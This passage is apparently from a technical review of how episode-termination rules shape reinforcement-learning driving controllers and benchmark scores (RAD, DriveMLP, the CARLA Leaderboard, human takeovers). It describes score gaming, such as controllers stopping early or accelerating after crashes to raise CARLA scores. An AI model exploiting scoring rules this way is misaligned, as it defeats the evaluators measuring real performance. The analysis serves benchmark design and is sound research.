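In the steps before a collision, Â is normally negative. Reducing L then shifts probability towards braking if the other road user is ahead, and towards accelerating if it is behind. The other three objectives shift probability between left and right in a similar way.

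Roach's loss pushes the policy toward braking after every collision. RAD trains the policy to accelerate away from a car behind, which suits log replay better than a real road because a replayed car never brakes to avoid a collision, while a real driver usually does.

Gao and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the method and measured the collision ratio, the share of the 337 test runs with a collision:

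- imitation alone: 0.229
- imitation and the ordinary reinforcement learning objective: 0.249
- imitation and the directional objectives: 0.187
- all three: 0.089.

The penalties and episode endings therefore made the controller safer than imitation alone only when the learner also had information about direction. The difference between 0.229 and 0.249 is only seven runs, and the results don't show how much repeated training runs varied, so the ordinary objective may have had no effect rather than a harmful one. The drop to 0.089 is much larger than chance differences between test scenes would explain.

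The effect of the deviation penalty is harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues removed the reward for position deviation, the collision ratio rose from 0.089 to 0.151, but the share of runs in which the car strayed more than 2 m from the human's path stayed at 0.042. They didn't specify whether episodes still ended when the car deviated too far. If the result holds up in repeated training, the penalty reduces collisions but not how often the car strays that far, which is odd because the penalty is meant to keep the car on the path.

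### How many collisions the limit could hide

If a test run ends at the deviation limit, there is no way to tell whether the car would have crashed a moment later, a problem known as competing events. Gao and colleagues state that training runs end at the first event. They don't say so explicitly for test runs, but their measures suggest it. They average the car's distance from the human's path only over the steps before any collision or deviation, and they add the ratios for different events to get totals, which would count some runs twice if one run could record several events.

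The table compares RAD with three systems that learned by imitation alone. The fourth column assumes that every run that ended in a deviation would have gone on to crash. If the test runs continued after a deviation, the collision ratio already includes any later collisions, so the fourth column is an upper limit either way.

| System | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio | Highest possible collision ratio | Average distance from the path |
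| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD | 0.335 | 0.314 | 0.649 | 0.304 m |
| GenAD | 0.341 | 0.291 | 0.632 | 0.265 m |
| VADv2 | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.513 | 0.273 m |
| RAD | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.152 | 0.257 m |

RAD's ratios correspond to 30 collisions and 21 deviations, and VADv2's to 91 collisions and 82 deviations. RAD would still have the lower collision ratio even if all 21 of its deviating runs had gone on to crash and none of VADv2's had. Gao and colleagues describe RAD's collision rate as three times lower, but the true factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.8, depending on how many of the deviating runs would have crashed.

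Closer comparisons can depend on the limit. Two of the versions that Gao and colleagues trained each lacked one directional objective:

| Missing objective | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio | Highest possible collision ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with moving road users | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| Position deviation | 0.149 | 0.063 | 0.212 |

The version without the objective for moving road users had a slightly lower collision ratio, by about four runs in 337, but it left the human's path far more often. If more than 13% of the deviating runs in both versions would have ended in a crash had they continued, this version would have crashed more often overall. A car that has strayed 2 m is probably in or near the next lane, so a crash rate above 13% seems plausible in dense traffic.

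*RAD-2* later compared several systems on 256 reconstructed clips from a benchmark that *Senna-2* (2026) introduced. This benchmark counts collisions over the whole run. RAD had a collision ratio of 0.281 and VADv2 had 0.422, so RAD still did better, but its ratio was two thirds of VADv2's instead of one third as in the earlier test. Collisions after a deviation might account for part of that change. However, the scenes also differ, and *RAD-2* reports no deviation ratio, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

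In the same test, 11.3% of RAD's runs had a collision caused by the car's own decisions, which is 40% of its collisions. Some of the others probably happened when replayed cars ran into RAD's car because it wasn't where the human driver had been.

The average distance from the path is an even worse guide to failures, because it leaves out everything from the first failure onwards, and controllers that learned by copying humans drive very much like humans until then. GenAD's average is within a centimetre of RAD's, although 63% of GenAD's runs ended in a collision or deviation, compared with 15% of RAD's. The version of RAD trained by imitation alone had the lowest average of all, 0.238 m, but more than twice as many collisions as the full version.

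### A deviation limit on speed

*DriveMLP* uses a much simpler controller, which receives the positions of lanes, vehicles and obstacles instead of camera images. It trains on 15-second scenarios from nuPlan with replayed traffic. Its reward at each step is

r = 0.7 × exp(−d/3k) + 0.3 × exp(−Δv/4)

where d is the distance between the car and the human at the same moment, k is the distance the human moves in one step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in m/s. Driving exactly like the human earns 1. Unlike RAD's position limit, this reward takes timing into account, so a car that falls behind loses reward even if it stays on the path.

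An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car leaves the drivable area or collides, or if its speed differs too much from the human's. The limit on this difference is 100%, and it applies only when the human is moving faster than 1 m/s. A car driving forwards can break it only by going more than twice as fast as the human. A parked car's speed differs by exactly 100%, so it never breaks the limit, even when the human is 100 m away.

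The rule therefore does little to keep the car where the replayed traffic is realistic. The reward does more, because it shrinks as the distance grows. It also never falls below zero, so the car can't gain by ending the episode early.

The controller makes one decision per second in training, with a discount factor of 0.7. Perfect driving has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, and a skilled controller that ends the episode loses that value and also receives the penalty of 1. Thomas and colleagues' bound guarantees that a penalty of 1.4 is enough to deter an unsafe action if the violation follows one decision later, and that 6.4 is enough if it follows three decisions later. *DriveMLP* tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, which gave scores of 85.6, 86.5 and 84.4 in nuPlan's reactive mode. The penalty of 1 worked well enough despite being below the bound, and doubling it didn't improve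 the score.

*DriveMLP* also removed each ending in turn and tested the resulting controllers with the official nuPlan score.

| Endings used in training | Score with replayed traffic | Score with reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| No off-road ending | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| No collision ending | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| No speed-deviation ending | 86.9 | 84.1 |

This is unusually direct evidence that ending rules can improve a driving controller, because every version was tested the same way after training. The two rules that end an episode after a physical failure matter most. Without the collision rule, the car can drive through a replayed vehicle and keep earning reward for staying near the human driver's recorded path.

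But removing an ending presumably also removes its penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Applying the penalty while letting the episode continue would separate their effects. *DriveMLP* doesn't report how much these scores vary across training runs, so the three-point effect of the speed limit is less certain than the ten-point effect of the other two endings.

Trained with all three termination conditions, the controller scored about as well as the best earlier imitation-based system, Flow Planner, in replayed traffic (90.4 each) and better in reactive traffic (86.5 compared with 83.3). The same network trained by behaviour cloning, which copies the human's action in each recorded situation, scored 53.6 and 32.4 respectively. That difference reflects the whole training method, including practice in situations caused by the controller's own mistakes.

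### An average that hides the failures

*DriveMLP* also compared training methods in a simple highway simulator with reactive traffic. A test run ended early if the car crashed or left the road. The comparison includes AIRL, which learns a reward from the expert's driving, and BC-RL, which alternates imitation with reinforcement learning. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

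| Method | Runs that ended early | Mean reward per run | Mean length in steps | Reward per step | Steps per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 48.7% | 17.20 | 23.56 | 0.73 | 48 |
| AIRL | 9.3% | 20.37 | 28.48 | 0.72 | 306 |
| BC-RL | 20.0% | 20.28 | 28.70 | 0.71 | 144 |
| *DriveMLP* | 7.3% | 21.02 | 29.17 | 0.72 | 400 |

Behaviour cloning failed in almost half its runs but still has the highest reward per step, because the average excludes the steps a car would have driven had it not failed.

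Although the total reward per run reflects the missing steps, because a shorter run collects less, it understates the gap. Behaviour cloning earned 18% less reward per run than *DriveMLP* but failed about eight times as often per step driven.

The failure rates are uncertain. Each is an average over three training runs with 100 test episodes per run, and the rate for behaviour cloning varied between runs with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. This uncertainty could explain the gap between *DriveMLP* and AIRL, but not the larger gap between behaviour cloning and *DriveMLP*.

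### Does the controller learn to recover?

*DriveMLP* gives some evidence about how much the lack of practice beyond a limit matters. It reports nuPlan tests with random errors added to the steering and acceleration commands. Under substantial noise, the paper's controller still scored above 82 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained system, fell from about 83 to nearly 40, even though half its training samples were disturbed positions from which it had to learn to recover.

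The controller can evidently correct small errors before they add up. The noise test provides much less evidence about whether it can recover once the car is beyond a deviation limit, because each run began with normal driving and the controller could respond to every error while the car was still on the road. To test recovery directly, researchers would have to start the car off the road, or at more than twice the human's speed, and count how often it returned to normal driving.

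Training also prepared this controller well for noise. During training it picks its actions partly at random and holds each one for a full second, so a poor steering choice takes the car some distance off course before the next decision. In the tests it chooses an action ten times a second and can correct an error much sooner.

The result also depends on how loose *DriveMLP*'s limits are. *DriveMLP* sets no sideways limit other than the edge of the drivable area, so its controller could practise returning from the next lane. The noise test therefore doesn't show how a controller trained with a 1 m limit would perform beyond that limit.

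*Lao Siji* gives separate evidence that practice inside a limit is valuable. AlpaSim scores a run as zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 m sideways from its route. The researchers let their controller drive and kept only the states before the first such failure. For many of these states, a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the route, and the controller trained on those paths. In a test on 433 scenes, runs that failed by leaving the road or route fell from 56 to 16. Omitting the correction paths from the final training lowered the average score by 0.117, from about 0.91.

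This controller improved without any practice beyond the limit, but its training data contained the right path, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find one by trial and error. The result may also apply only to steering. The correction paths never included slowing down, and the number of front collisions stayed at about 15.

A penalty that grows towards the deviation limit can give a reinforcement learner an earlier signal. RAD's position penalty is zero at a deviation of 1.9 m and applies in full just beyond 2 m. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead penalized lateral distances between 1 m and 4 m in AlpaSim. It also ended the episode, with a further penalty of 1, if the car collided, left the road or crossed a boundary.

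The graded penalty encourages the controller to turn the car back while it can still recover, but the penalty adds up at every step. It can reach 1 per step, as much as the one-off penalty for ending the episode, and the controller makes two decisions a second. A car that needs two seconds to return from near the limit could therefore lose more on the way back than by ending the episode at once. Returning is then better only if the expected reward from the driving that follows is large enough to make up the difference.

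## How ending rules change test scores

A test needs its own rules for when a run ends, which can differ from those used in training. Suppose a car clips another vehicle after 200 m, then drives the remaining 800 m of its route without another fault. One test would count the route as completed and log the collision. Another would count the run as failed, and a third would score it 60 out of 100. CARLA researchers have used all three methods since 2017.

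### The first CARLA benchmark and NoCrash

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and its first benchmark, which is now mostly of historical interest. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the route would take at 10 km/h. The benchmark logged collisions and let the car continue. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds that a collision could end a run only indirectly, by delaying the car until time ran out. Routes on the hardest task averaged about 770 m in the training town, so the limit was about 277 seconds. A car cruising at 20 km/h would need half that time, leaving more than two minutes to get moving again after a crash.

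Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a modular system with separate perception, planning and control, a system trained to imitate human drivers, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on the hardest task in the training town. Each collision figure is the sum of the published rates for cars, pedestrians and static objects. The last column estimates how often each system would have reached its goal without a collision, assuming that collisions occur at random along the route and independently of whether the system reaches the goal.

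| System | Reached the goal | Collisions per km | Reached it without a collision (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular | 77% | 0.21 | 65% |
| Imitation | 83% | 0.65 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 4.16 | Under 1% |

The imitation system leads by six points if the car may drive on after a collision, but probably trails by about 15 if the first collision counts as a failure. The true figures in the last column are probably higher, because a car stuck against a wall can collide several times in a run it would have failed anyway. If most of the imitation system's collisions happened in a few bad runs, it might keep its lead.

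The reinforcement learning system was at a further disadvantage because its training episodes ended at the first collision. In the test, it had to keep driving after collisions, which it had never practised.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) proposed NoCrash, a stricter benchmark that has since been superseded, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Any collision above a fixed magnitude ends the run as a failure, but running a red light does not. They argued that infraction counts become unreliable when a car keeps driving after an infraction. For example, if it leaves the road and then hits something, it is unclear whether to count one infraction or two.

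*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) tested the same controller on both benchmarks because the older one counts a run as successful even if the car collides with something.

In NoCrash, collisions and timeouts are competing events, because a car that has crashed can no longer time out. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports the two separately. The table shows failures per 100 runs in a new town for two controllers, one that uses only the current camera image and one that also uses earlier ones.

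| Controller | Collisions, regular traffic | Timeouts, regular traffic | Collisions, dense traffic | Timeouts, dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current image only | 52 | 30 | 73 | 22 |
| Current and earlier images | 33 | 42 | 43 | 52 |

In dense traffic, both controllers fail in about 95 runs out of 100. The second has 30 fewer collisions and 30 more timeouts than the first. It has the copycat problem, in which a controller learns to repeat its previous action, so a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped. A stationary car does less harm than a moving one, but the lower collision count doesn't mean the second controller handles traffic better.

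### What the CARLA Leaderboard penalizes

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, lets the car continue after a collision but reduces its score. All three versions of its rules, set out in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and the corresponding pages for 2.0 and 2.1 (the current version), define the driving score for a route as the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1.

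Five events end a route early:

- the car strays more than 30 m from its route
- the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, which counts as "blocked"
- the route takes too long
- the simulator and the controller lose contact for 60 seconds
- the controller's code produces an error.

None of these events has its own penalty. The car keeps its points for the distance covered, and the test moves on to the next route.

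All other infractions only reduce the score. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, each one multiplies the score by a factor. Version 2.1 adds up a coefficient for each infraction and calculates

infraction penalty = 1/(1 + sum of coefficients)

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
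| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | – | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Getting stuck in a traffic scenario for 4 minutes | – | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly for the traffic | – | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Distance driven off the road earns nothing, but it doesn't end the route.

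Suppose a car drives half its route without an infraction, keeping up with the traffic, and then stops for good. After three minutes, the blocked rule ends the route and the car scores 50. The alternative is to finish the route with one or more vehicle collisions.

| Outcome | Score in 1.0 and 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop halfway, no infractions | 50 | 50 |
| Finish with one vehicle collision | 60 | 58.8 |
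| Finish with two vehicle collisions | 36 | 41.7 |
| Finish with three vehicle collisions | 21.6 | 32.3 |

In every version, stopping halfway beats finishing with two collisions.

Two papers can also use the same name for different scores. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a "driving score" that it describes as following Leaderboard standards, but it multiplies the completion rate by the average reward instead of an infraction penalty. Its runs end at the second collision.

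### Stopping early to raise the score

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop under version 2.0. Let L be the route length in kilometres and I the average factor by which infractions reduce the score in each kilometre. After d kilometres, the expected score is approximately

100 × (d/L) × I^d

Each extra kilometre increases route completion but also multiplies the score by an infraction penalty, I. The score peaks at d = −1/ln I kilometres, whatever the length of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own controller, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km on routes of about 10 km. Because both figures were estimates, the team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

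The table shows average results for the same controller on 20 long routes, first driving on and then stopping early.

| Test | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose more than fivefold although the driving skill was the same. Zimmerlin and colleagues took second place in one track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge with a controller that completed about 12% of its routes. They report that no good entry completed more than about 18%, and conclude that all the good entries stopped early, either explicitly or implicitly. A car that gets stuck also has a low completion rate, so we can't tell from these figures how many teams stopped early on purpose.

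The problem mostly affects long routes. Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA tests, has routes of about 150 m, so all but the very worst controllers would finish before the score started to fall.

Zimmerlin and colleagues propose multiplying the completion rate by an infraction factor, I, calculated from the infractions per kilometre driven. If infractions occur at a steady rate, I stays the same however far the car drives, so the score rises in proportion to distance. On a 10 km route, two vehicle collisions give I = 0.6^(2/10), or about 0.90, so finishing scores about 90, compared with 50 for stopping halfway without an infraction. On a 1 km route, the same two collisions give I = 0.36, so finishing scores 36 and stopping halfway is better.

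The rate may not be steady in practice. With the stricter factors in Zimmerlin and colleagues' new score, I was 0.18 when the controller stopped early and 0.07 when it drove on. This may be because one mistake leads to another. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe cars that passed roadworks in the oncoming lane, failed to move back and then often hit oncoming traffic. If we multiply the published averages, driving on should still give the higher score, roughly 5 compared with 2.

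The CARLA Leaderboard announced version 2.1 for March 2025 because participants had learned to stop early, and said that the new formula would end the practice. For a controller that makes mistakes at a steady rate, the formula does. An I of 0.43 corresponds to about 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre, which gives these scores on a 10.3 km route:

| Version | Stop after 1.18 km | Finish the route |
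| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

Version 2.1's formula removes the incentive to stop early for controllers that crash often, but hardly changes it for a good controller that is near the end of a clean run and can tell when a crash is likely. Suppose a car has completed 90% of its route without an infraction and there is a difficult junction ahead. Stopping gives a higher expected score if the chance of hitting a vehicle there is above 25% under version 2.0, or 24% under version 2.1.

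Version 2.1 also penalizes later collisions less. On a completed route, the first vehicle collision lowers the score by 41 points, the second by 17 and the third by 9. A car that hits a vehicle 40% of the way along its route and stays there scores 23.5. If it drives on, hits a second vehicle and finishes the route, it scores 41.7.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes an imitation-trained controller that often kept accelerating into further collisions after a crash, because it had learned only from successful drives and had no example of what to do next. According to the paper, continuing to accelerate can raise the score, since the car may get clear and resume its route.

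A car can score even higher by waiting for the scenario to time out. CARLA then removes the other road users, and the car can finish with one collision and one scenario timeout, which gives a score of 47.6 in version 2.1. But the scenario times out after four minutes and the blocked rule applies after only three, so a car that stands completely still for most of the scenario may lose the rest of its route. On a real road, a driver who has hit someone should stop and stay, but this scoring system rewards that choice least.

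### When touching a lane marking ends the run

*InDRiVE* ends a run when the car collides, leaves the road, drives in the wrong direction, crosses a lane marking or stalls for one minute. The time limit is 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

These rules catch lapses that other tests miss. The Leaderboard has no penalty for crossing a lane marking, so a car that drifts over a line on an empty road and returns would lose no points. After 10,000 steps of training on collision avoidance, *InDRiVE*'s controller succeeded in every run on the straight and right-turn routes in both towns, so it never crossed a marking there. Each set of 50 runs draws on three random seeds for traffic and five for the starting position, which allow only 15 combinations, so many runs were probably near repeats and the evidence is a little weaker than the number of runs suggests.

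The strict rule prevents anyone from measuring how often the car would have crashed. *InDRiVE* publishes a single failure rate without a breakdown by cause. For the collision-avoidance controller in the unfamiliar town, that rate averages 5.2%. The collision rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every failure was a harmless touch of a line, to 5.2%, if every failed run included a crash or would have gone on to one. The range is much wider for the controller before this extra training, which failed in 26.8% of its runs. RAD's deviation limit creates similar uncertainty, although RAD reports collisions and deviations separately.

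The rule also counts some successful evasive manoeuvres as failures. *InDRiVE* fixes the brake at zero, so the car can slow down only by coasting. If the car ahead stops suddenly, the controller may have to steer around it, which on most roads means crossing a marking. The swerve then counts the same as the crash it prevented. On the two-turn route in the unfamiliar town, *InDRiVE* succeeded in 85.6% of runs and the next-best method in 80.3%, but the difference could come from fewer collisions or fewer touched lines.

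A breakdown by cause would need care here, because identical stalls could be counted under different causes depending on when they happened. The stall rule takes 600 of the 1,000 steps to apply, so a car that stops for good after the first 40 seconds reaches the time limit before the stall rule applies.

### What simulators do with a crashed car

When many cars drive in one simulation, a crash can end the run for one car while the others continue. GPUDrive, which replays or simulates traffic in scenes from recorded drives, can be set to ignore a crash and let the cars continue, stop them where they are, or remove them. The table gives the expected effects of each setting.

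| Setting | Collision rate | Share of cars reaching their goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | A crashed car can go on to hit others | Crashed cars can still succeed |
| Stop | Other cars can run into the wreck | Crashed cars fail and may block those behind |
| Remove | No second collisions, and a clearer road | Crashed cars fail, but the others have more room |

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) let cars continue in both training and testing. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goal, 0.44% had a collision and 0.31% left the road or touched its edge. Another 0.14% did neither but missed their goal.

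These figures add up to more than 100% because some cars crashed and then reached their goal. Only 0.19% of cars missed their goal, 0.14% without an incident and about 0.05% with one. At least 0.44% of cars crashed or left the road, so about nine in ten of those cars still counted as reaching their goal. If every incident had ended the car's run, the goal rate would have been between 99.1% and 99.4%, assuming the other cars drove the same way. The difference is small because these cars rarely crash. For a controller that crashes in a fifth of its runs, ending runs at a crash could lower the goal rate by almost 20 points.

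The length of a run matters more here, because the collision rate of 0.44% is for runs that last nine seconds at most. At that rate, a car would have about 1.8 collisions in an hour of driving, or one every 28 km at an average of 50 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because the simulator counts any contact between the boxes that represent the cars, and the recorded scenes may be busier than ordinary driving.

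Simulators also differ in how they treat the other party:

- In the first version of CARLA, a pedestrian whom the car hits disappears, and a new one appears elsewhere. The car can drive on immediately and can't hit the same person twice.
- *TorchDriveEnv* (2024) lets cars overlap and counts the overlap as a collision. Two cars that pass through each other in 15 steps could therefore produce one collision or 15, depending on how the researcher adds them up.
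- *GarchingSim* (2024) moves other vehicles elsewhere when they crash, so that their accidents never affect the ego car. This keeps a test focused on the ego car's own mistakes, but it never has to deal with a wreck in its lane.

### What a test report should include

Delavari and colleagues list success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common measures in CARLA research. Readers can't tell from any of these why each episode ended or how far the car drove. Five additions to these measures would make results comparable across different ending rules.

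Recording why each episode ended requires one extra field in a log file. The Leaderboard's result files already contain the final status of each route and a list of infractions with their positions. Researchers need to decide in advance what to record when two ending rules apply at the same step. A table of causes also takes up more space in a paper than a single success rate.

The distance driven takes even less work to report, because any simulator that measures progress already records it. Readers need it to interpret averages such as lane deviation.

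Failures per kilometre are easy to calculate from these two figures, but measuring them precisely takes a lot of driving. If a car drives D kilometres without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/D per kilometre, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a car fails less than once per 100 km, researchers need 300 km without a failure, or ten hours of simulated driving at 30 km/h. To show that it matches the San Francisco figure, they would need about 74,000 km, or 2,500 hours. Where the distance isn't available, failures per step are a reasonable substitute, as in the calculation for *DriveMLP*.

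Researchers should also let test runs continue past the limits that ended episodes in training. They can apply any stricter rule afterwards by cutting the record at the first violation, but they cannot recover the missing part of a run that stopped early. To address the objection Codevilla and colleagues raised, they can report first failures separately from later ones.

The extra simulation time depends on how often the controller fails. For *InDRiVE*'s collision-avoidance controller in the unfamiliar town, continuing every failed run to the 100-second limit would add at most about five seconds per run on average. A controller that fails in half its runs could need up to 50 more seconds per run. In log replay, the extra driving may be too unrealistic to score, so the best option is to report the lowest and highest collision rates consistent with how the runs ended.

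The last addition is a set of runs that start outside the training limits, to test whether the controller can recover. For a controller trained with a 1 m sideways limit, the car could start 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 m from the lane centre on either side, with three headings and four speeds. Running all 72 starts for 20 seconds each takes 24 minutes of simulated driving. Choosing fair starts takes more work than running them, because some will be doomed states, from which no controller could recover. A planner with full access to the map can help identify these. If the planner recovers from a start and the trained controller doesn't, the controller is at fault. If both fail, recovery may be impossible, and researchers should report that start separately.

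## When a person ends the run

A simulator can end an episode when the car is exactly 1 m from the lane centre. In a real car, a safety driver takes control when the driving looks dangerous, and a passenger may end a ride because it feels uncomfortable. Two drivers may react to the same drift at different moments, and the same driver may take longer to react in the afternoon than in the morning.

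### Learning to drive on 250 metres of road

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a controller on a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on 250 m of private road. The controller received the speed, the steering angle and images from one forward-facing camera, and it set the steering and a target speed. The safety driver ended the episode by taking over when the car left its lane and seemed unable to recover, then put the car back in the centre of the lane.

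The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the total for an episode was the distance driven before the takeover. The takeover had no penalty of its own, but it deprived the controller of future reward, which is never negative for a car driving forwards.

| Controller | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in a 250 m test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
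| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The compressed images came from a second network that learned to summarize each camera image in a few numbers. The controller that used them drove less than the length of the road in training and then completed the whole road. If the published distance includes all its training, at least 54 m of the completed road was road it had never driven by itself in training.

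The car spent little of the training time driving. At 10 km/h, the highest speed allowed, it would cover 299 m in less than two minutes. Updating the network took about 25 seconds after each episode.

Kendall and colleagues describe the value of a state as the average distance the car will travel before an infraction. This is only loosely true, because their discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of later rewards. If the controller acts ten times a second, as their system diagram indicates, a reward two seconds away counts for about 12% of its full value. The controller therefore learned to avoid takeovers in the next second or two, or the next 3 to 6 m at top speed, which was enough to keep a slow car in its lane.

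The controller got no practice beyond the point where the driver took over. The driver could evidently still recover the car from there, so these were not strictly doomed states, but the learner did not record how the driver did it. The controller also got no practice above 10 km/h, because exceeding that speed ended the episode.

The car also never learned about other traffic. If someone else needed the road, the driver could end the run and "undo" the episode, which restored the controller to its earlier state. This kept a good run from counting as a failure but also deleted the good driving. The car was more likely to meet other traffic on a longer run, so the deletions probably removed more good driving than bad. Recording the interruption as a truncation would have kept those steps.

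The safety driver's comfort limited what the car could try even before a takeover. Kendall and colleagues added random variation to the controller's actions to make it explore. They note that smaller, steadier variation is easier for the driver to anticipate but covers fewer situations. In a simulator, they found that "conservative" termination produced a better policy, but they give no figures, so this finding adds little to the conflicting experiments on race tracks and walking robots.

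### Letting the person drive on

An episode can continue after a person takes over. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, let the person drive until the controller can continue, and record what the person does. Their method uses no reward. Whenever the person overrides the controller, it gives the person's action a value of +1 and the controller's rejected action −1, then spreads these values to earlier steps by bootstrapping.

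With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring a bonus for varied actions, an action ten steps before a takeover gets a value of about −0.9 as long as the controller would still make the same mistake. Once the controller has learned to do what the person did, the same action gets about +0.9. The controller therefore learns to avoid a difficult situation only until it can handle it. In Kendall and colleagues' design, the controller gets no examples of how to handle the situation.

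Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real unmanned ground vehicle, and report that the vehicle learned to drive within a practical training time. The method requires a person's constant attention, especially early in training, when the person does most of the driving.

The method labels the rejected action −1 whether the person prevented a crash or was merely nervous. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025) offers a way to check in simulation whether the intervention was needed, by predicting the path the car would have taken without it. On a real road, the check would depend on how well it predicts what other drivers would have done, such as braking or moving aside.

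### A passenger who loses patience

A passenger may put up with one harsh lane change but end the ride after several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this by giving every action in every situation a hidden cost. The costs add up, and at each step the person ends the episode with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b is a measure of the person's patience. Suppose b is 6 and each harsh lane change costs 1. If the car makes no more of them, the formula gives these figures:

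| Harsh lane changes so far | Chance of ending at each step | Average number of steps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 404 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 |

The road can look identical in all three cases, so the controller has the same problem as with CARLA's hidden timers. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated cost to the observation makes the best possible policy achievable.

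The person never states the costs, so the method estimates them. A neural network assigns a cost to each recent action, and the formula turns the sum into a probability of ending the episode. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit when the person did and didn't intervene. An episode that ends at step 300 provides 299 examples of the person letting the car continue and one of the person stopping it. For a version with a limited number of states, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each cost shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the error takes about four times as many visits.

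In practice they train three networks and use the lowest estimate, so the controller treats an action as tolerable to the person until the data suggest otherwise. This is reasonable when the only risk is discomfort. With a safety driver, it would mean trying doubtful manoeuvres to see whether the driver reacts.

The method also replaces the fixed discount factor with 1 − P, the chance that the person lets the ride continue. In the example, each step counts 99.75% as much as the one before when the passenger is calm, and 50% as much after six harsh lane changes. The value then includes the expected loss from an ending, even without a termination penalty.

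When the discount depends on the passenger's patience, a controller that has already annoyed its passenger loses almost nothing by doing so again. If the car receives a reward of 1 per step, the first harsh lane change reduces the value of the ride from 404 to about 149, but the seventh reduces it only from 2 to 1.4. The practical method counts only recent costs (those from the last 30 decisions in the driving tests), so the passenger's patience can recover if the ride lasts long enough.

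Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game with an endless five-lane road, where the controller earns reward by overtaking. In one experiment, the simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road, and the episode became more likely to end as the car collected them. In the other, a model of human judgement ended the episodes. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over five training runs. Policy gradient methods, the baseline, adjust the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward.

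| Method | Coin experiment | Human-judgement experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Policy gradient with memory | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| Policy gradient with a termination penalty | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| Learned costs, adjusted discount | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| Learned costs, no adjusted discount | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 0.7 |
| Learned costs, adjusted discount and a penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

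In the coin experiment, the method earned 47% more than the best baseline, although the paper's text describes this as double. In the experiment with human judgement, its lead over a simple termination penalty is too small to be reliable with five runs. Adding a penalty for the estimated costs at every step clearly improved the results with human judgement but worsened the coin results. Adjusting the discount helped in both experiments.

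For the human data, five supervisors watched driving by controllers that ranged from random to expert. Their instructions, deliberately vague, were to end a run when they saw "continual discomfort". A model trained on their 512 endings then replaced them in the game. No person stopped the controller that was learning, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to driving styles missing from the recordings. The scores measure overtaking and don't count collisions separately.

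### When a controller learns to avoid being stopped

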